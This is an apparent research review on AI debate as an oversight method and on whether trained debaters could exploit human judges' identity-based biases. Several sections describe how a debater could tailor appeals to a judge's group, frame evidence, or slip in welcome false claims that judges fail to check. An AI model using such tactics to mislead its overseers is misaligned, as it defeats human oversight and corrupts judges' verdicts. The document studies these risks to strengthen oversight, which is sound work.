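Whether an error is systematic depends partly on what the debater can detect about the judge. Suppose a remark gains Alice 10 points with supporters of gun control and loses her 10 points with opponents. If the pool of judges is evenly split, she gains nothing on average by making the remark to everybody. But if she can guess a judge's side correctly 70 per cent of the time, and makes the remark only to judges she thinks are supporters, it gains her 4 points on average in the debates where she uses it. So a debater can still be rewarded for tailoring arguments to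 each judge, even when balancing the pool has removed the reward for favouring one side in every debate.

### What debate theory assumes about judges

The complexity theory behind the original proposal assumes that judges are limited but make no errors, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Later work makes weaker assumptions, which identity-protective cognition may still violate. For example, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows the judge to be biased as long as she is willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias.

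*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's case concerns an AI system that does AI research inside the company that developed it.

Debate is meant to reach the same answers as *M*, an imaginary process that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge to decide each line of argument. Running *M* would take far too much computation, so debate follows only one line. But matching *M* is useful only if *M* is right. If the judges are biased in the same direction on the steps that matter, *M* will give a biased answer, and a debate that works perfectly will reproduce it.

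Buhl and colleagues therefore need two further assumptions: that people's systematic error is small enough, and that the simulated judge copies people accurately. They suggest testing the first with trial debates on questions whose answers are known. They also admit that the results may not carry over to other questions, that there may be biases nobody has thought to look for, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable. The second assumption doesn't protect against a bias that people have, because an accurate copy will have it too.

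Restricting the system to questions about AI research and excluding value judgments reduces the problem. The first restriction would rule out the handgun question, but the second alone would not, because whether bans lower crime is a matter of fact. Factual questions about AI could also become politicised. If researchers split into camps over how dangerous AI is, someone's answer to whether a safety test works might come to signal their camp.

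They also suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Bob could then stop Alice from basing her argument on a politically loaded comparison. However, Alice might also block good evidence that the judge would otherwise have accepted, so developers would need a way to check the reasons for blocking.

### A limited number of errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that could tolerate some systematic error. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show it is false. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of all questions.

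If Alice's false claim depends on a few steps that the judge gets wrong, Bob can correct those steps and win. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. A true claim about handguns would therefore need support beyond a few loaded comparisons.

A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, including most of those on which the truth offends her group. Trained debaters might steer their disagreements towards these questions. If half of the questions that reached her came from that 1 per cent, she could be wrong about half the time even though her judgement had not got worse. Irving accepts that, for this reason, a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee safety. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to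 judges, but they still have to assume that the judges are mostly right about those.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. He also worries that Bob could overrule every answer relevant to the question, since those answers might cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. For example, if one question in 10,000 is about handguns and ε is 1 per cent, Bob could overrule everything the judge says about handguns, and Alice could not win even with a true claim.

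Irving replies that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes give better answers to compare with a judge's. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option he admits is not amazing. This helps developers choose ε, but it doesn't remove the second problem, which is that a protocol that protects against every possible error on a narrow subject may be unable to reach any conclusion about it.

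Bowkis and colleagues question the more basic assumption that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each of the small questions that a debate breaks a large one into. On difficult subjects, experts may still disagree about the small questions. Dividing the problem is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but a simple part may not be easier to judge if it is politically loaded, like Bob's comparison of the two fractions.

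### Can the opponent expose the appeal?

Debate's main defence is that Alice's opponent, Bob, can point out what she is doing. He could tell the judge that Alice's remark is irrelevant to the figures, and ask whether she would accept the same comparison if it favoured a ban. Irving and colleagues propose instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has revealed it, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody can define honesty well enough in advance, and the debaters might collude on lies that sound consistent.

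Exposing a bias could work well when people are ashamed of it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. If a debater argued against an applicant because of the applicant's name, the argument might look obviously racist, and at least some judges would reject it. A judge who sees her position on guns as common sense may have less reason to be embarrassed by an argument that appeals to it.

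Exposing an appeal to the judge's group removes the incentive to make it only if judges accept the objection often enough. Suppose such an appeal raises Alice's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent if the judge ignores Bob's objection, but lowers it to 30 per cent if the judge accepts it. Alice gains 10 points in the first case and loses 20 in the second, so the appeal raises her average chance of winning whenever judges accept the objection less than a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why training may still encourage such appeals even if judges occasionally see through them.

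Bob's objection is itself discordant for a judge who wants Alice to be right. The judge might accept it in a debate about skin cream and dismiss it in one about guns. Bob also has less to expose if Alice has used only true facts and chosen the ones the judge's group likes best. He would have to show what she left out, and the judge would have to give those facts their proper weight.

A correct objection can fail to persuade a judge even when political loyalties play no part. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used AI models to judge solutions to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In one of the other pairings, a critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge confidently rejected the objection after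 writing out a check in which the program handled zero as a special case, which the actual code did not do.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge has to check an objection, not just summarise it. They did not train debaters on the verdicts, so their results do not show what would happen if debaters learned which objections a judge fails to check. A judge with a stake in the answer might check an objection carefully when it helps her side and carelessly when it does not, and both debaters could learn this pattern.

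The truthful debater can learn from the same pattern. If supporters of gun control dismiss Bob's criminologists but trust a police chief who campaigned for a ban, Bob will win more often by citing the police chief's figures, and training will reward him for it. Irving and colleagues expect good debaters to try to influence judges' belief bias in one direction or the other. They think these attempts would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

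## Can evidence be framed to suit the judge's identity?

Identity-affirming framing means presenting evidence so that accepting it supports, or at least does not threaten, the listener's group identity. Bob uses it when, instead of a criminologist, he cites a police chief who campaigned for a handgun ban. Experimenters have also tried linking the evidence to a policy the listener's group likes, reminding the listener of something she values in herself, and arguing from her moral values.

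### A remedy the group can like

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested a two-channel model of science communication in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. In this model, people who hear a scientific claim take in both its content (channel 1) and its social meaning (channel 2), the cues that suggest whether they can accept the claim and remain in good standing with their group. Clearer evidence improves only channel 1, so it may not persuade someone who associates the claim with her opponents.

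Hierarchical individualists, for example, may resist climate science because they associate it with restrictions on industry. Geoengineering, the use of large-scale technology to offset climate change, instead suggests that human invention can overcome natural limits, which hierarchical individualists like to believe. The researchers predicted that people would disagree less about a climate study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits.

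The working paper *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes an experiment with about 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, they called for research into geoengineering instead. The third, a control, was about paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same account of a climate study, which the researchers had assembled from two real articles, and rated how convincing and unbiased it was.

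The working paper's statistical model implies that readers with strongly opposed worldviews were about 1.7 standard deviations apart in their judgments of the study after a story on emission limits, 1.4 after the control story on traffic lights and 1.2 after one on geoengineering. (This treats one point on each worldview scale as a standard deviation.) Readers were more divided after the emissions story than after the geoengineering story in both countries, but the difference was larger in the United States. However, Kahan and colleagues describe the division after the geoengineering story as comparable to that in the control group. The experiment therefore shows that a proposed remedy can affect how people judge a study, but not that geoengineering reduces disagreement below its usual level. Kahan and colleagues reply to this objection that real life has no control group, because people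 normally hear about climate science while arguing over what to do.

The gap also narrowed because both groups' ratings moved. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. Kahan and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because they aim to remove the meanings that divide groups, not to make anyone accept a particular study. That aim is reasonable for public discussion, but a judge of AI debate has to find the right answer. If the study was sound, the geoengineering story improved the first group's judgment and worsened the second's.

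Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects instead that the geoengineering story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to the views of people who advocate geoengineering. If he is right, the researchers made one scientific claim more acceptable by adding a misleading one. A debater in training could do the same. If Bob's true figures on handguns win more often when he adds an exaggerated promise about some other way to reduce crime, training will reward the exaggeration too.

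### Affirming the person

Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, holds that people want to see themselves as good and capable. A political belief can support that self-image, so evidence against the belief is threatening. According to the theory, someone who has just thought about another source of self-worth, such as being a good friend, can take the evidence more seriously.

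Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* with students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. In their first study, some of the 72 students wrote about a personal quality they valued, such as a sense of humour. Others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Each student then read a scientific report that contradicted their view. The students who had written about a valued quality responded more favourably to the report (0.18 against −0.23 on a standardised scale), but their attitudes to the death penalty changed no more than the other students' did.

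The second study used a stronger affirmation. The experimenter told some of the 80 students that they had scored in the top 5 per cent on a test of social perceptiveness. After reading the report, 62 per cent of these students moved at least two points towards its conclusion on a seven-point scale, compared with 40 per cent of students who received no feedback.

In a third study, which was closer to AI debate, supporters and opponents of abortion rights considered a debate between two activists, one from each side. Self-affirmed participants were more critical of the activist they agreed with than other participants were. *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation*, which quotes a 2002 review by Sherman and Cohen, adds that everyone left the debate more confident in their original view, but self-affirmed participants' confidence grew less.

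The death penalty reports were fictitious. Students who supported the death penalty read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after those states adopted it. Opponents read the same passage with "higher" changed to "lower". The two reports could not both be right, yet self-affirmation made students more receptive to whichever one they received. It may have made them more open-minded by correcting an unfair resistance to unwelcome evidence, or it may have made them easier to persuade of anything. The experiment cannot show which, because it had no weak report for them to reject.

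*Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) found that the benefit depends on what people have in mind. In a pilot study, students who considered themselves patriotic or unpatriotic read a report critical of American foreign policy. For half of them, the experimenter wore an American flag pin and said the study was about current events. For the rest, she wore a white lab coat and said it was about rational judgment. Some students wrote about living up to an important value, and others about failing to do so.

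Patriots rated the report lower than the other students did, except when students had affirmed themselves and the experimenter wore the flag. When she emphasised rationality instead, the bias remained whether or not students had affirmed themselves. This is awkward for AI debate, where developers would presumably tell judges to be rational. Cohen and colleagues also found that affirmation made people in a negotiation over abortion law more willing to compromise when their convictions were prominent, but less willing when the goal was to compromise.

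People in the comparison group wrote about a personal failure, which may have made them more defensive, so part of the difference could come from that threat rather than the affirmation.

### What larger tests of self-affirmation found

*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues) lists 13 earlier political studies of self-affirmation with positive results. Seven had fewer than 120 participants, and the three main studies in *Bridging the Partisan Divide* had 43, 35 and 39. Most of the results also depended on an interaction, meaning that affirmation worked for some people or in some conditions but not others. Interactions are hard to measure with small samples, and if researchers can choose which interaction to report, some will look convincing by chance.

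Lyons and colleagues then combined 11 studies by eight research teams, with more than 8,300 participants. The outcomes ranged from belief in conspiracy theories to factual beliefs about climate change. The theory predicts an effect mainly among people whose identity is under threat, so the researchers estimated the difference between affirmation's effect on those people and its effect on others. On outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was −0.019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. That interval is wide, but some individual studies were more precise. In the largest, with about 3,800 participants, the estimates for two kinds of conspiracy belief were 0.02 and 0.01, and neither interval extended beyond 0.05.

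This is good evidence that self-affirmation has little effect on political attitudes in general, but it is less decisive about whether self-affirmation changes how people weigh evidence. Five of the teams, including the one with the largest study, measured beliefs or attitudes without first giving people any new information. The studies that did supply information found similarly small effects, but they had fewer than 1,900 participants in total. None closely replicated the death penalty experiments. Lyons had also asked colleagues for unpublished "file drawer" studies, which are more likely to have had disappointing results, while journals are more likely to publish successes.

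Self-affirmation can also do harm. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman, 2009) cites research in which it led people to process information less deeply. A judge affected this way might be more open to an unwelcome objection but also less likely to notice if it was wrong. For now, there is little reason to expect a few minutes of writing about friendship to make judges of AI debate more accurate.

### Arguing from the listener's own values

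Moral reframing means arguing for a position with values that matter to its opponents. It draws on research by Jonathan Haidt and others, who find that liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer applied this to environmental messages in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). When they presented pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity, liberals and conservatives largely stopped differing in their environmental attitudes.

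Their *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended the approach to other disputes. Conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument appealed to patriotism, and liberals were more receptive to military spending when the argument appealed to fairness. Most later experiments have supported moral reframing as a means of persuasion.

A typical message on a familiar dispute probably has a much smaller effect than the most striking results suggest. Across 76 American experiments with about 76,000 participants, messages about climate change shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a person who received one of these messages would be more accepting of climate change than a person who did not about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect. The experiments tested many approaches besides moral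 reframing, and neither the type of message nor people's party made a reliable difference.

Moral reframing also fits a debate over facts less well than a debate over policy. Someone who learns that a policy serves a value she holds has a new reason to support it, and can change her mind without bias. But whether handgun bans lower crime does not depend on whether they are patriotic or fair, so an appeal to patriotism has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, meaning it is not evidence for either side. Such an appeal can improve a judge's verdict only by making her willing to consider statistics she would otherwise dismiss, and it misleads her if it changes her verdict in any other way.

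People may be reluctant to argue from values they do not hold, but training to win contains no such restraint.

### Who makes the argument

The closest human parallel to an AI debater choosing how to appear is an experiment on opinions about the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. American health officials recommended the vaccine for girls aged 11 or 12, but proposals to make it compulsory for schoolgirls caused a political dispute. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) asked 1,538 American adults about the risks and benefits of vaccinating all girls.

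One group of 254 people answered without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read a short argument for vaccination and one against, with no named source. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments beside photographs of two fictional policy experts and lists of their books. The researchers had created four experts, all white men at major universities, and used their books to suggest a different combination of worldviews for each. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers randomly decided which two experts each participant saw and which side each expert took.

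They then calculated how close each participant was to the two experts. On a map with hierarchy on one axis and individualism on the other, the distance between two people is:

√(*h*² + *i*²)

Here *h* and *i* are the differences between their scores on the two scales. The measure of cultural affinity is the distance to the vaccine's supporter minus the distance to its opponent, so it is higher for people closer to the opponent. Each additional point of affinity raised the perceived risk by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, with a standard error of 0.07.

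The table shows the estimated perceived risk for people with opposing worldviews, where 4 is the highest. The last three rows come from the statistical model, not from the average responses of people who saw exactly those pairings.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
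| Hierarchical individualist against the vaccine, egalitarian communitarian for it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same two experts with their sides swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Two experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The groups moved apart when given balanced arguments, even without named experts. The gap was widest when experts took the sides people would expect of them, and it almost closed when the experts swapped sides. The pattern was similar for hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. Comparisons between the first two rows and the rest are less secure because the researchers ran the part with named experts four months later. The effect of swapping the experts does not have this problem because it comes from random assignment within one group.

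The swap reduced disagreement between the groups without giving them better evidence. Hierarchical individualists saw less risk and egalitarian communitarians saw more, so if the health officials were right about the vaccine, the first group moved towards the truth and the second moved away from it. Both groups saw more risk than people who had read nothing. Agreement between judges with opposing values is therefore weak evidence that a debate has gone well.

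### What if both debaters choose how to appear?

Kahan and colleagues advise against arranging for experts to take unexpected sides. They consider it unrealistic, because nobody controls who says what in public debate, and likely to backfire if people suspect manipulation. For example, in 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered compulsory HPV vaccination, and observers thought this might weaken conservative opposition. Then people learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the legislature overturned the order.

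Debaters' appearances are easier to control in AI debate, because training can shape them. If Alice and Bob both learned to sound like the judge, their advantages might cancel out, and judges might be about as divided as if neither debater had shown an identity. This resembles the last row of the table, where the gap was 0.50, close to the 0.57 for anonymous arguments.

The effects cancel only if both debaters are equally convincing in the role. In the experiment, every expert was equally likely to argue either side. In a real debate, a judge who supports gun control may suspect a trick when someone who seems to share her values argues that bans fail. Alice would not face that suspicion. If Alice is wrong about the ban, the competition over appearances would favour the false answer.

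Kahan and colleagues prefer what they call a pluralistic argument environment, in which people see advocates with varied values on both sides. The advocates must really hold the positions they defend, so that the organisers can be open about what they are doing. If developers assign an AI debater, Alice or Bob, to one side, it does not meet this condition merely by adopting a persona. It could come closer by citing real people with different values who reached the same conclusion.

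### When does a frame help the truth?

There is a good case for letting debaters frame evidence to suit the judge. Plainly presented evidence is not neutral if the judge already associates it with her opponents, and the arguments about HPV divided people even when nobody's name was attached. Suppose the correct likelihood ratio for Bob's figures is 4, but a judge who supports gun control uses 1. If a different presentation leads her to use 4, she is treating the figures as she would treat ones about skin cream. Forbidding Bob to reframe them would preserve Alice's unfair advantage.

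The argument against these techniques is that they work whether or not the evidence is true. Self-affirmation made people more receptive to invented reports with opposite conclusions, and the HPV experts had the same kind of influence whichever side they took. If Alice's study is worthless, its likelihood ratio should be 1, and a presentation that persuades the judge to use 4 creates an error. The judge may feel just as fair-minded as when a presentation corrects one.

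Researchers could tell the two apart by giving judges both sound and unsound evidence, with and without the frame. The table shows invented results.

| | Judges who accept sound evidence | Judges who accept unsound evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No frame | 40% | 20% |
| A frame that reduces bias | 65% | 20% |
| A frame that makes judges credulous | 65% | 45% |

Judges accept sound evidence equally often under both frames, but they differ in how often they accept unsound evidence. Without a frame, judges are twice as likely to accept sound evidence as unsound evidence. The first frame raises this ratio to 3.25. The second lowers it to 1.4, so developers learn less from a judge's acceptance than they would without a frame. The experiments on geoengineering, self-affirmation and the HPV vaccine did not compare responses to sound and unsound evidence, so they show that presentation can change how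 people respond to a claim, but not whether it helps them tell good claims from bad ones.

For AI debate, the test should also let both sides use the frame. If judges are right 60 per cent of the time when neither debater uses it and 67 per cent when both do, the frame helps the correct side more. A fall to 53 per cent would mean it helps the false side more. Researchers would need to report these figures separately for judges who like and dislike the correct answer. The geoengineering story moved these two groups in opposite directions, so a combined figure could hide a loss in one group behind a gain in the other.

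Researchers could also show judges the same evidence in plain form after the verdict and explain how the debater had framed it. A judge who still accepts the evidence, and can say why it is strong, was probably not relying on the frame alone. If she changes her mind, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have realised that the evidence was weak, or the plain version may have made it threatening again. Including unsound evidence in the test would help here too, since judges who have learned to weigh the evidence should abandon unsound claims more often than sound ones.

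## Do AI systems persuade better by appealing to identity?

In the experiments on framing, people wrote the messages in advance for whole groups. A language model can write a new message for each listener and adjust it during the conversation, so it might exploit a judge's identity more effectively. Researchers have tested this by giving models information about each listener. The gains in persuasiveness have mostly been small or uncertain, and models have gained much more from making many factual claims.

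### Telling the model who it is arguing with

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition in a ten-minute online debate with either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to find arguments that would persuade that person. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

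When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without those details. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human opponents did not benefit from having the details.

GPT-4 with personal details persuaded better than people did, but the experiment does not establish that the details were the reason. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attribute to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the details raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent (*p* = 0.07). The advantage of GPT-4 with the details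 over people was also uncertain on the ten topics where opinions were strongest, which are the most relevant to identity-protective cognition.

Salvi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's wording was much the same whether or not it had the personal details, on measures such as analytical language and emotional tone. It may still have used different arguments for different people, which these measures would not detect.

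Other tests of tailoring have had mixed results. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages were more influential when ChatGPT matched them to a person's psychological profile. However, a message can suit someone's personality without appealing to any group they belong to. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, describe a more relevant experiment, in which a model's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographic attributes. They tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected that others might find a benefit. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports a later study in which highly customised messages did no better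 than a single basic argument.

### Tailoring compared with facts

These experiments were too small or too narrow to show how tailoring compares with other ways of making a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In each conversation, a model tried to move a person towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

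The models used personal information in three ways. Some received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations that also included details such as party and ideology. In the third, a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, used all this information to choose between possible replies.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a model's effect on attitudes.

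| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Reward model, with open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 |

Personal information had a positive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but it made the models only about 5 per cent more persuasive. None of the three methods added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personal information did on average.

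The researchers also told some models to use moral reframing and others to use deep canvassing, which involves drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both groups were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that theories of politically motivated reasoning give reasons to doubt that facts persuade people and to use strategies like these instead. The results support the opposite view, at least when current AI systems carry out these strategies.

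However, a model that fills its reply with moral values has less room for facts. The models told to use facts made the most factual claims, so the comparison changed both the type of appeal and the amount of information. It does not show the effect of adding a moral appeal to the same facts, and a debater such as Alice could use both.

An earlier test, *The Moral Debater* (2022), asked liberals and conservatives to rank computer-generated arguments by effectiveness. One type appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, another appealed to care and fairness, and a third was not given a moral frame. Conservatives ranked one of the two morally framed types first 75 per cent of the time, and liberals did so 63 per cent of the time. Random ranking would give 67 per cent, so the frames had little overall advantage. However, liberals ranked the argument from loyalty, authority and purity first only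 23 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that a frame has to match the audience. Such rankings are an unreliable guide to what changes people's minds.

### How much of the advantage comes from volume?

In the British experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

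Conditions with more claims may also have differed in other ways. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of volume more directly by limiting how much the AI could write. It compared AI systems instructed to argue from information with several kinds of human persuader, in conversations with 6,923 people. The next table shows how far each persuader moved people's attitudes on British policy questions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

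| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

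The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

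This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how quickly, but weaker evidence that the number of claims was the reason. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. They made less than half as many claims as the restricted AI but were equally persuasive, so either each of their claims had more effect or something else they did also helped.

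Appealing to values probably did not make the human persuaders more persuasive. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so those who relied less on facts may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the experiments in which researchers randomly assigned strategies to models.

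The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The fading matters for political campaigns, but it would not protect an AI debate, because the judge gives her verdict straight away.

### Can facts change beliefs tied to identity?

Many of the 707 political issues may have had little to do with anyone's identity, and facts might work less well on beliefs that people care about more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought facts could hardly change because believers have a psychological need for them. GPT-4 Turbo gave 2,190 people evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale),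 and the effect was still there two months later. According to the preprint's abstract, the dialogues worked even for people whose belief was deeply entrenched and very important to their identity.

Not everyone accepts that this refutes the psychological theories. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs that led people to these beliefs remain. The article also notes that most participants still believed the theory afterwards, so the evidence did not override everything else. But participants would not have changed their minds at all if they had given it no weight.

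GPT-4 Turbo tailored its evidence to what each person believed, which is different from appealing to a group. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was not compelling or specific enough. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than the researchers had thought, provided it relates to what people believe. In the handgun debate, Bob could do something similar without knowing how the judge votes, by finding out why she doubts his comparison of cities and answering that doubt.

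Follow-up studies tried to find out which part of the dialogue mattered. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. The paper's title suggests that the facts were the important ingredient. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the dialogues also work whether or not people recognise their partner as an AI, so special trust in machines probably doesn't explain the effect. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the result to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic ties in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

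These studies count against the idea that facts cannot change beliefs tied to identity. They are weaker evidence about identity-protective cognition as Kahan defines it, because a belief can be important to someone without being a sign of loyalty to a group. Someone who stops believing the moon landing was faked, for example, may lose no friends over it. The studies also don't compare how people respond to equally strong evidence for and against their group's position, so they cannot rule out a milder bias that slows changes in belief without preventing them.

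### False claims that suit the judge

The same methods can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned of this, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite later research in which AI systems persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

Pushing AI systems to produce many claims seems to make falsehoods more common. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, this fell to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues found 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

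The falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same relationship with persuasion. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

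Identity could therefore matter more for which false claims a judge accepts than for how a debater addresses her. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students seemed to look harder for faults in unwelcome arguments. If judges do the same, Alice would not need to praise supporters of gun control to persuade a judge who is one. She could make 20 claims about handgun bans, including a few false ones that the judge would like to believe, and the judge might check only Bob's claims.

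This is an inference, since neither of the two large studies reports whether people missed more false claims when those claims suited their politics. One result suggests that the effect may be modest. A reward model that was given people's party and ideology could have picked replies with facts they would welcome, yet the gain from personal information was below one point. But it chose from only 12 to 20 replies each time, all written under the same instructions. On present evidence, large numbers of unchecked claims are a greater danger than appeals to a judge's group, but the two could work together.

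### What would change in a debate?

In most of these experiments, one AI system argued without an opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to AI debate. The participants in Salvi and colleagues' study argued back, but each was both the opponent and the person being persuaded. In AI debate, Bob could point out Alice's false claims and make as many claims as she does. If both debaters made 37 claims, neither would have an advantage from volume, and a small gain from appealing to the judge's identity might decide a close debate.

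Bob may also not have room to answer all of Alice's false claims. Alice can state a false figure in one sentence, but he may need a paragraph to show why it is wrong. If she makes seven false claims and he has room to answer three, he has to guess which ones the judge believed.

The listeners also had no financial reason to reach the right answer, unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. The 2026 study paid human persuaders large bonuses but paid listeners only for taking part. Most of the issues were policy questions with no agreed correct answer, so a 13-point change might have left someone's opinion better or worse informed. Rewarding accuracy might make judges check claims more carefully, but these experiments cannot show whether it would, or whether judges would then check welcome and unwelcome claims equally.

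Another important difference is that debaters can be trained on judges' verdicts. The closest equivalent is the reward model in the 2025 experiments, which learned from 56,283 conversations which replies changed people's minds. But it only selected from replies that another model had written, and it learned from people with a range of political views. A debater trained only with judges from one side of politics could adapt its arguments to them without having any personal details about them.

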